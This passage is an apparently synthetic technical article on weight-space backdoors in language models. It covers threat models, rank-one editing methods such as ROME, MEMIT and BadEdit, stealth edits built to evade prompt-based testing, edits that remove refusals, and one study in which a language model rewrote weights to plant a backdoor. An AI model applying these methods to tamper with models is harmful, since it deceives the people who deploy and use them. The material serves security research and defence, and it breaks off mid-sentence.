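# Weight-space backdoors in large language models, and why input-space certificates do not cover them

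## Backdoors in model weights: what they are and what they are not

A weight-space backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a language model by directly changing its weights, the numbers stored in the model. The model answers normally until its input contains the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or condition. It then produces an output the attacker chose. Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to 2017, when the BadNets attack hid them in image classifiers by poisoning the training images. Direct editing of weights came a few years later, first in image models and then in language models. Weight-space backdoors matter to anyone who runs a model that someone else made. They also matter to research on certified robustness, a field of defence whose best-known proofs deal with altered inputs and take the model's weights as given.

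### Tokens, parameters and checkpoints

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The architecture is the set of operations in that computation and their order. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers those operations use, and researchers write them collectively as $\theta$. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, has about 494 million parameters.

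Most current language models are transformers, a design that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes as follows:

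$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately. In the 2017 design it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

that is, a multiplication by one matrix, a step that sets negative values to zero, and a multiplication by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The embeddings, the attention matrices, $W_1$, $W_2$ and the rest are all parameters. Many published edits go into the feed-forward matrices.

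Developers save a model's parameters in a file called a checkpoint and share it. The main public site for this is Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. A repository typically holds the weight files, a configuration file and a descriptive page called a model card. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes the workflow that worries security researchers, in which someone publishes a model, a developer downloads it with one line of code and connects it to tools, and the model may go into service without anyone examining how its weights behave.

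People also share smaller files called adapters. The method in *LoRA* (2021) leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. The adapter file only needs to contain $A$ and $B$. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of such adapters, and users often merge them into a model and deploy the result after little more than a quick sanity check.

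### Triggers, and how researchers measure success

A trigger is best thought of as a condition on the input, of which a fixed string is the simplest case. The classic trigger is a rare string. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used strings such as "cf", reasoning that with a common word, the backdoor would be set off by accident and later training would probably overwrite it. Triggers have since become more varied. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, by Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), includes examples such as a dropped letter, an added sentence, a change of grammar, mock-Elizabethan style, an exclamation mark in place of a full stop, a topic, and a sequence of questions over several turns of a conversation.

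Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger in it, $y^*$ for the attacker's chosen answer, and $f_{\theta'}$ for the tampered model. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta'}(T(x)) = y^*\big],$$

where $D$ contains only inputs whose correct answer is something other than $y^*$. Without that restriction a perfectly honest model would score hits. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, worked with a set of news articles on four topics and took "Sports" as the target. They added a trigger word to 1,710 articles that had nothing to do with sport. Before any tampering, their models put between 0.58% and 1.64% of these articles under Sports by mistake, and that is the baseline against which an ASR of 100% should be read.

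The attack success rate (ASR) means little alone. An edit that made the model answer "Sports" to everything would reach 100%, but people would notice it within minutes. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and Wang and colleagues add the rate at which the model labels untriggered articles as Sports. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a single symbol at one place in the prompt as the trigger, and they also test the same symbol in the wrong place, doubled, or followed by a full stop. They count errors separately for positive and negative film reviews. If an edit makes the model misclassify more positive reviews but fewer negative ones, the two changes can cancel out in the overall clean accuracy.

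All these figures are measurements on samples, and most defences are also evaluated this way. A filter that cuts ASR from 100% to 2% in an experiment may still fail against attacks that the experiment didn't include. The guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes most mitigations in the field as empirical and limited, adopted because they appear to work. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of yet, alters a given decision. For text, researchers commonly derive one by analysing a vote over many altered copies of the input. The proof holds only if its premises do, and one of those premises concerns the weights.

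### The definition and its neighbours

Suppose an attacker replaces the parameters $\theta$ of a finished model with $\theta'$ and leaves everything else alone. Liu and colleagues specify what "everything else" covers: the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the architecture, the code that runs the model and the template that formats prompts. Any new behaviour must then reside in the edit, $\theta' - \theta$. The edit is a weight-space backdoor if

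$$f_{\theta'}(x) \approx f_{\theta}(x) \ \text{ for ordinary inputs } x, \qquad f_{\theta'}(T(x)) = y^* \ \text{ for most } x.$$

The $\approx$ matters because no experiment checks every ordinary input. A claim that a model "behaves as before" can therefore cover only the inputs someone tested. Tanveer edited about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, and found that the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same at every position checked in eight reference prompts. As Tanveer points out, this does not demonstrate identical behaviour on all harmless inputs.

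Several other attacks produce similar symptoms by changing something else.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on the stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-space backdoor | Selected parameters of a finished model | Direct change |
| Poisoned training data | Examples on which somebody else trains | Change through the victim's own training |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Data and objective of a training run the attacker controls | Change through the attacker's training |
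| Malicious adapter | A separate file of corrections | None until a user merges it |
| Architectural backdoor | The network's operations | None needed |
| Template backdoor | The program that formats prompts | None |
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads while in use | None |
| Adversarial input | The input alone | None |

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't modify the model directly. NIST gives the example of datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. The developer then creates the backdoor by training the model on that content. An auditor might find the poisoned examples, but an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no such examples.

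The line between malicious fine-tuning and direct editing is less clear. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, by gradient descent, on a new dataset, but several direct editing methods also use gradients. BadEdit, an influential method from 2024, uses them to compute a local target before changing the weights, and Tanveer uses them to choose which rows of a matrix to alter. Such methods count as direct edits because the attacker computes a change to selected weights without training the whole model on a poisoned dataset. This convention is reasonable, but another author could draw the line elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, describe fine-tuning on poisoned data as a common way of "editing model weights".

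A user can inspect or remove an adapter while it is stored separately from the base weights. *LoRA* recommends merging the two for speed, by computing $W = W_0 + BA$ and saving the result. The saved file is an ordinary checkpoint that no longer stores the adapter as a separate part.

Whoever plants a backdoor in a model's weights creates a weakness and knows in advance which input will exploit it. Prompt injection and adversarial inputs leave the model unchanged. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. An adversarial input exploits a weakness that the model already has and that the attacker must find.

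### Backdoors in the architecture and the template

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor into the design of an image classifier. They connected the raw image to a late layer through a small detector. When a small checkerboard trigger appears in the corner of the image, the detector outputs large values that overwhelm the later layers. Otherwise it outputs roughly zero, so the network trains and performs as usual.

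They compared this architectural backdoor with a poisoned-data attack and with a "handcrafted" backdoor written directly into trained weights, which is a weight-space backdoor as defined above. Before any further training, accuracy on triggered images fell to 10.0% for the architectural backdoor, 10.1% for the poisoned data and 19.6% for the handcrafted edit. The researchers then fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor was gone after one pass through the new data and the poisoned-data backdoor faded slowly, while the architectural one stayed. Finally, they discarded all the weights and retrained on photographs of faces. Only the architectural backdoor survived, and the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold.

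The last result follows almost directly from the definitions, since discarding the weights removes anything stored in them. The fine-tuning result is more informative, but it comes from small image networks and does not settle how well edits to language models survive fine-tuning. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) treats survival through full retraining as the distinguishing feature of architectural backdoors.

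Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, applied the idea to the language models BERT and DistilBERT. When their added module detects trigger words, it adds a large amount of random noise to a layer. On a dataset of emotional messages, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.6%, while its accuracy with the trigger dropped to 23.6%. The attack disrupts the model's answer but cannot choose a new one, so it does less harm when there are only two possible labels. On one dataset of film reviews, BERT still classified about 61% of triggered reviews correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

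A downloaded model may contain a program as well as a network. Chat models come with a template, a short script that runs each time the model answers and puts the user's message in the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) showed that a modified template can watch for trigger phrases and insert hidden instructions. To the user, this looks the same as a backdoored model. But the weights are identical to those of a trusted copy, so the attack falls outside the definition.

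### Three hard cases

"Weight poisoning" is the name Kurita and colleagues gave their attack, and it suggests direct editing. Their problem was that the victim would fine-tune the downloaded model before using it, and might erase the backdoor in doing so. If $\mathrm{FT}$ stands for the victim's fine-tuning and $L_P$ for a loss that is small when the backdoor works, the attacker wants

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta\, L_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)),$$

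without control over $\mathrm{FT}$. They approximated this by training on $L_P$ plus a penalty,

$$\lambda \max\!\big(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top} \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big),$$

which applies whenever a step of the victim's training would, to first order, undo the backdoor. On a standard sentiment task the version they called RIPPLe turned every triggered negative sentence positive, with clean accuracy of 93.1% against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The penalty mattered most when the attacker lacked the victim's data and had to poison with other film reviews. Ordinary poisoned training then flipped 14.5% of the sentences, and RIPPLe flipped 99.8%.

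All of that is gradient descent on poisoned examples, so Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues class the work with training-time poisoning. In a second version, however, the researchers edited the weights directly before training, by overwriting the embeddings of the trigger words with an average taken from words that suggest the target class. The attack as a whole is malicious fine-tuning preceded by a small weight edit.

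*PoisonGPT* (2023) is the opposite case, a direct edit to the weights with no trigger. Huynh and Hardouin used a published fact-editing algorithm to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is limited evidence of stealth, because a toxicity benchmark does not test knowledge of space history.

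PoisonGPT is an example of parameter poisoning, a malicious change to the weights, but it is not a backdoor. The useful test is whether the triggering condition should matter to the correct answer. A stray "cf" should not change the sentiment of a film review, so comparing the same review with and without it reveals the backdoor. A question about the moon landing has no equivalent version without the trigger, and everyone who asks it gets the false answer, with no action by the attacker. Surveys now accept topics as triggers, so one could object that the moon question is itself a trigger. Topic triggers do blur the test, and an edit that slants every answer about one politician could reasonably be classified either way.

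Arditi and colleagues found that a simple change to the weights nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The change affects every user and every prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish behaviour controlled by an explicit input condition from a general drift in a model's safety behaviour, though they add that one attack can produce both. A weight edit that removes refusals is an example of general drift.

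### One backdoor, several routes

Wang and colleagues installed the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by different methods. For the direct edits, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, rewrite the weights.

| Route | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on poisoned data | 94.79% → 94.02% | 100% | 99.84% |
| LoRA training on poisoned data | 95.35% → 94.86% | 100% | 96.66% |
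| Direct edit of the fully fine-tuned model | 94.79% → 94.50% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Direct edit of the LoRA-tuned model | 95.35% → 95.16% | 100% | 0.11% |
| Direct edit of the original model | 72.70% → 73.40% | 100% | 0.07% |

Nobody could tell from these models' answers which route produced each one. The number of changed parameters differs enormously between routes, but only someone with the exact starting checkpoint can count them, and people who download a model from a stranger usually don't have that checkpoint.

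Anyone who can write to a checkpoint can set its weights to any values, including those that any training run, poisoned or not, could produce. A weight-space backdoor is therefore distinguished by the attacker's access and method, which the finished file may not record. A limit on how many training examples an attacker may corrupt does not restrict an attacker who edits the weights directly and leaves the training data unchanged.

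### Who can write to the weights

Sending queries to a chatbot does not let anyone change its parameters. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary who has write access to the model before it is distributed or deployed, and they do not claim that a public interface provides this access. NIST calls this capability "model control" and includes public fine-tuning services under it. Li and colleagues rightly treat such services separately, because a customer who can only upload examples and look at outputs can change the weights only through training and cannot choose individual values.

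An attacker's easiest route is to act as an uploader, since anyone may download an open model, change it and publish the result. An uploader lacks a reputation, so Huynh and Hardouin imitated EleutherAI's name by calling their repository "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, their page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model would give false information. Hugging Face lets only an organisation's own administrators upload under its name, so the trick depended on users mistyping the name or not noticing the missing letter. Kurita and colleagues suggested that an attacker could also present a model as a mirror of well-known weights or as specialised for some field.

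An insider at the organisation that makes the model needs permission to alter the file before release and must do so without colleagues noticing. The organisation then releases the tampered checkpoint under its own name. If the insider changes the file before the organisation signs it or publishes its checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the contents), the file will pass every later check of its origin. Tanveer points out that a checksum establishes only that a file matches an expected fingerprint, and that knowing where a checkpoint came from is separate from knowing how it behaves.

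An attacker who breaks into a download mirror, a company's storage or the machine that runs the model needs ordinary hacking skills and write access to a disk or to memory. In this case the developer's original is still clean, so a fingerprint obtained through a trusted channel would expose an altered file, but not a change made in memory after the file has loaded. Bit-flip attacks, which alter individual bits of the stored weights, can work at that stage.

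Each of these attackers can read the whole model and does not need training data. The editor in Wang and colleagues' experiments had no task examples and could not run the model it was changing. But a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, which write access alone does not ensure. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to deliver it, for instance in an email that a spam filter will read or a document that an assistant will summarise. If it is a common phrase or a topic, ordinary users will eventually supply it themselves, but somebody is also more likely to notice the backdoor.

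## How a change to one layer ties a trigger to an output

Most published weight edits change the transformer's feed-forward layers, because researchers have a usable account of what those layers do. On this account, a layer stores associations, each linking a pattern in the text to a contribution to the model's answer. A backdoor is then one more association, linking the trigger to the attacker's answer.

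### The feed-forward layer as a store

The account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who rewrote the layer's formula as a sum. Without the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where the "key" $k_i$ is a column of $W_1$ and the "value" $v_i$ is the matching row of $W_2$. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector with every key, which is large when the two point the same way. Each key with a positive result adds its value to the output, in proportion to the match.

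Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. Graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in its key's strongest passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

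A typical input also activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its values ranked first. The layer combines many entries rather than looking up a single one, so anyone who adds an entry has to account for hundreds of others contributing at the same time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description.

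The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) uses a coarser version of this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole list of activations after the first matrix as a single key $k$. The second matrix, written as $W$ acting on column vectors, turns that key into a value, $v = Wk$. One matrix can hold many such pairs approximately if the keys point in sufficiently different directions.

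### Deriving the rank-one edit

Suppose someone wants the layer to return a new value $v$ for one particular key $k$ and to behave as before otherwise. Put the keys that ordinary text produces side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$. The task is to find the new matrix $W'$ that solves

$$\min_{W'} \;\|(W' - W)K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v.$$

The quantity to be minimised is the total squared change in the layer's output over ordinary keys. (The ROME paper starts from a slightly different problem, in which $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, and reaches the same answer.) Write $C = KK^\top$. This is the covariance of the ordinary keys, up to a constant factor and without subtracting the mean, and it records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint,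 gives

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

The constraint $W'k = v$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The column $v - Wk$ is the correction, the difference between the output the attacker wants for the trigger and the layer's current output. The row $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ acts as a detector. The layer multiplies it by each incoming key to determine how much of the correction to add. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the detector less sensitive to directions that ordinary text uses a lot and more sensitive to directions it hardly uses. The denominator scales the update so that the layer adds exactly the full correction for the trigger's own key.

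Any other key $q$ receives a fraction of the correction, which one can call the leak:

$$\ell(q) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The change has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. It is simple to describe but not sparse, since it usually alters every number in the matrix. Certificates over parameters address the separate question of how small an edit can be and still flip an answer.

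ROME computes the key $k$ by averaging the layer's activations over several contexts. It finds the value $v$ by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the rest of the model give the wanted answer. The weights stay fixed during that search, and the formula above then changes them in one step.

### A two-dimensional example

In a layer whose keys have only two coordinates, an ordinary key of $(1, 0)$ and a trigger key of $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlap considerably. If ordinary text uses both directions equally, $C$ is the identity matrix and the edit's leak onto the ordinary key is $0.6/1$, or 60%, which would wreck the model's normal behaviour.

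Now suppose ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. The numerator becomes $0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.006$ and the denominator $0.36 \times 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.6436$, so the leak is 0.93%. The trigger and the ordinary key overlap as much as before, but the detector now responds almost entirely to the second coordinate.

| Key | Share of the correction, $C$ = identity | Share of the correction, $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ |
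|---|---|---|
| Trigger (0.6, 0.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary key (1, 0) | 60% | 0.93% |
| Unusual key (0, 1) | 80% | 124% |

Clean behaviour can survive an edit because the formula disturbs ordinary inputs as little as the constraint allows. But as the last row shows, a benign but unusual input that points along the neglected direction receives more than the full correction. Tests of clean accuracy consist mostly of ordinary inputs, so they seldom include the inputs where these side effects occur.

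Measurements on real models fit the arithmetic. ROME wrote 7,500 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The edited model preferred the false answer in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. On related subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. In GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, this figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. The damage is small, but these related subjects are a harder test than unrelated questions, on which ROME left accuracy at 24.2%.

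### Many keys at once

ROME writes one association at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands. Put the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the corresponding corrections into a matrix $R$. The edit is then

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT includes it as a term in a least-squares problem, which allows some error. For a single key, a standard matrix identity shows that the MEMIT edit is the ROME edit multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. In the example above, with $s = 0.6436$, the MEMIT edit would apply only 39% of the trigger's correction. MEMIT compensates by spreading the change over several consecutive layers and recalculating the remaining correction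 at each one.

MEMIT handles large numbers of edits much better than ROME. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

### BadEdit

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to present backdoor insertion as a knowledge-editing problem. A fact has a subject whose key is fairly stable, but a trigger can appear in any sentence, and attention mixes the surrounding words into its vector before it reaches the edited layer. The trigger therefore has a different key in each context, and an edit built on one key may fail for the others.

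BadEdit uses several. It takes a small set of task examples, makes a triggered copy of each with the attacker's answer, and computes a key and a value from every copy. The edit to a layer has two parts of the MEMIT form:

$$\Delta = R_b K_b^\top (C + K_b K_b^\top)^{-1} + R_c K_c^\top (C + K_c K_c^\top)^{-1}.$$

The part with subscript $b$ ties the triggered keys to the attacker's answer. The part with subscript $c$ uses the clean copies and their correct answers to offset the damage the backdoor part would do to the same task.

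Fifteen examples were enough for the edit because it writes the association between trigger and output directly into the weights, whereas fine-tuning has to infer from the data that the trigger alone determines the answer. BadEdit reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 15 poisoned film-review examples gave an ASR of 73.65%, and that reaching 97.37% took 1,500 examples. Each of those training runs also reduced the model's performance on an unrelated question-answering task by about a quarter. The 15 examples used for the edit do not include the 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text used to precompute the matrix $C$, which protects the rest of what the model has learned. Larger models also seem to need more examples, since with 5 to 11 examples the attack worked considerably better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model than on one with 13 billion.

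The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks. In the results below, the models answered without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Task and forced answer | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR | ASR after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Film reviews, "Negative" | 57.80% → 57.80% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | News topics, "Sports" | 51.88% → 52.22% | 99.95% | 99.91% |
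| GPT-2 XL | Mother tongue, "Hungarian" | 42.41% → 41.82% | 99.84% | 99.92% |
| GPT-2 XL | Opinions, negative | – | 96.40% | 82.50% |
| GPT-J | Film reviews, "Negative" | 64.22% → 64.33% | 100% | 89.34% |
| GPT-J | News topics, "Sports" | 61.48% → 62.53% | 100% | 85.13% |
| GPT-J | Mother tongue, "Hungarian" | 44.53% → 45.45% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| GPT-J | Opinions, negative | – | 96.92% | 84.39% |

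The clean accuracy of 57.80% on two-way classification of film reviews is not much better than guessing, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The scores with a few worked examples in the prompt are better evidence that the change preserves clean accuracy. GPT-2 XL went from 86.12% to 86.08%, and GPT-J from 92.66% to 92.55%. Performance on unrelated question answering changed by less than half a percentage point on nearly every measure. The method also worked on Falcon-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with success rates between 91.59% and 100%.

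Common words made worse triggers. The attack's success rate was between 86% and 92% with "love" and "beautiful", and 94% or more with rare words and phrases. Li and colleagues suspect that a word with many established uses is hard to tie to one new output. The leak formula also suggests that common words make worse triggers, because a common word's key probably lies in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, where $C^{-1}$ suppresses the detector. When the researchers renamed the negative class from "Negative" to "Bad" at test time, success on film reviews dropped to about 60%, so the edit had evidently tied the trigger to a particular word more than to the idea of a bad review.

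### What later training does to an edit

The last column of the table shows how often the backdoor still worked after the researchers fine-tuned the edited models. For film reviews and news topics, they used the full clean training set, and fine-tuning on clean data is also a standard way to remove a backdoor. For the other two tasks, they used a general set of instructions. The success rate was at least 82% on every task.

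Results for edited facts are more mixed. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method, and found that most edits decayed. In one of the worst cases, LoRA training reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. Those edits were made with AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT. MEMIT edits in GPT-J held up better. Training only the edited layers removed more edits than training all layers. With 100 edits to Llama 2, success fell to 66% when only the edited layers were trained and stayed at 98% when all layers were. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that edited facts were more fragile than facts a model had learned in its original training.

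Several differences could explain why BadEdit's backdoors lasted. Fine-tuning changes a matrix only along the keys that its training data produce. Clean data doesn't contain a rare trigger, so fine-tuning may barely change the matrix along the trigger's key. This explanation is incomplete, because the fine-tuning data in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also had little to do with the edited facts, and some of those edits still disappeared. The edits that survived tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano", and BadEdit's answers include common labels. It may also matter that BadEdit uses 15 examples of one rule, which could reinforce each other, whereas 1,000 separate facts compete for space. Nobody has separated these explanations, and Cheng and colleagues tested no triggers.

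BadEdit is now best read as the first description of the method, since its models date from 2019 to 2023 and its targets were mostly single words. *DualEdit* (2025) reports that edits of this kind often make safety-trained chat models begin to comply and then refuse halfway, and *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) reports that the models often agree without giving any real help. Both replaced BadEdit's objective with one designed to control refusals. GPT-6 Astra's edits showed that task examples are also no longer needed, at least for small models.

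### Which layers carry a backdoor

If backdoors always sat in the same few layers, a defender would know where to look. The idea that a model stores facts in particular places comes largely from causal tracing, which the ROME paper used to choose where to edit. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts, such as one about the Space Needle, and added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6.

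BadEdit took its layers from these results, but its own tests show that the choice matters little across a wide range of layers. In GPT-2 XL the attack was close to 100% effective anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, and clearly weaker only in the first ten layers and the last five. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already cast doubt on the connection between tracing results and the success of factual edits. It found that, once one knows which layer was edited, tracing explains at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Tracing shows where information passes in an unedited model, but an edit can take effect elsewhere.

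Backdoors that arise through training look different. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average, which removes the information it carried about the input. Replacing the feed-forward output of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 29% to between 13% and 19%. From layer 9 upwards, the replacement made no significant difference. They also tried to write a backdoor into the clean model, using simplified replacements for two early feed-forward parts and altered trigger embeddings, but the ASR was only 6%.

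A backdoor that works 29% of the time is a weak one to study, and Lamparth and Reuel say their findings do not apply to surgical edits of matrices. Another of their experiments suggests that training puts a backdoor in whichever weights it is free to change. Freezing a single feed-forward part during the poisoned training reduced the ASR to between 12% and 14%, and it made little difference whether that part was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22.

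*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, with trigger phrases that make the model switch from English to French or German. It found that the models form a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French and German, so the backdoor partly reuses existing components of the model.

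In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal vectors of two of these models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a vector as a combination of a few recognisable features. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the running vector that passes from layer to layer had more effect. In the best case for French, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the rate of French replies by 79 percentage points. An auditor who finds a feature that identifies the trigger therefore may not be able to disable the backdoor by removing that feature.

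*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports experiments in which the layers most important to a backdoor shifted from layer 18 to layer 4 after the researchers added more backdoors to the same model. A backdoor's location thus depends on how it was inserted, and an inspection of only early or only middle layers would miss some backdoors.

### The limits of linear edits, and a way around them

Each rank-one edit also changes the layer's output for every key $q$ for which $k^\top C^{-1}q$ is not zero, in practice nearly all of them. One edit does little harm, but the harm accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that answers about neighbouring subjects grew steadily worse. After enough edits with either ROME or MEMIT, the model abruptly lost its earlier edits and its usefulness. This limits a company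 that wants to correct thousands of facts more than an attacker who needs one backdoor.

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the leak by making the detector nonlinear. The attack replaces one neuron, which is one row of the layer's first matrix and the matching column of the second. The new neuron activates only if the incoming vector is very close to the one a chosen prompt produces. For other inputs, the activation function returns practically zero, so the new column adds practically nothing. The trigger is a complete prompt, so the attack is narrower than BadEdit's but harder to set off by accident.

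They also proved a bound on such accidents. For prompts drawn at random from a distribution $D$, the probability of activating the detector is at most

$$2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1 + n)}, \qquad n = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the layer's vectors for two random prompts and $\delta$ depends on the detector's threshold. The number $n$ is a measure of intrinsic dimension, that is, of how many directions the vectors really spread out in. Substituting it into the bound leaves simply the square root of $P$, which is roughly the chance that two random prompts produce nearly the same vector. If that happened for one pair in a million, a random prompt would activate the edit at most once in a thousand tries. Experiments on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B did much better than the guarantee. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the test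 data activated the detector. The edits worked best about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. Some damage remained, and in later layers it came mainly from losing the neuron that the edit had overwritten.

A second theorem limits a tester's chance of setting off the backdoor when the attacker draws the trigger at random, for instance by adding random typing errors to a prompt. The same kind of bound applies to any fixed test prompt, so a tester with a list of $N$ prompts has at most $N$ times that small chance, however sensibly they chose the list. The theorem covers only testing by prompts. Comparing the checkpoint with a reference checkpoint would still show the replaced row and column.

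## Edits that change free text and remove refusals

BadEdit mostly tied its trigger to a single word, such as "Negative" or "Sports". A chat model writes long answers, and its developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. It chooses an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer to a prompt $x$ is

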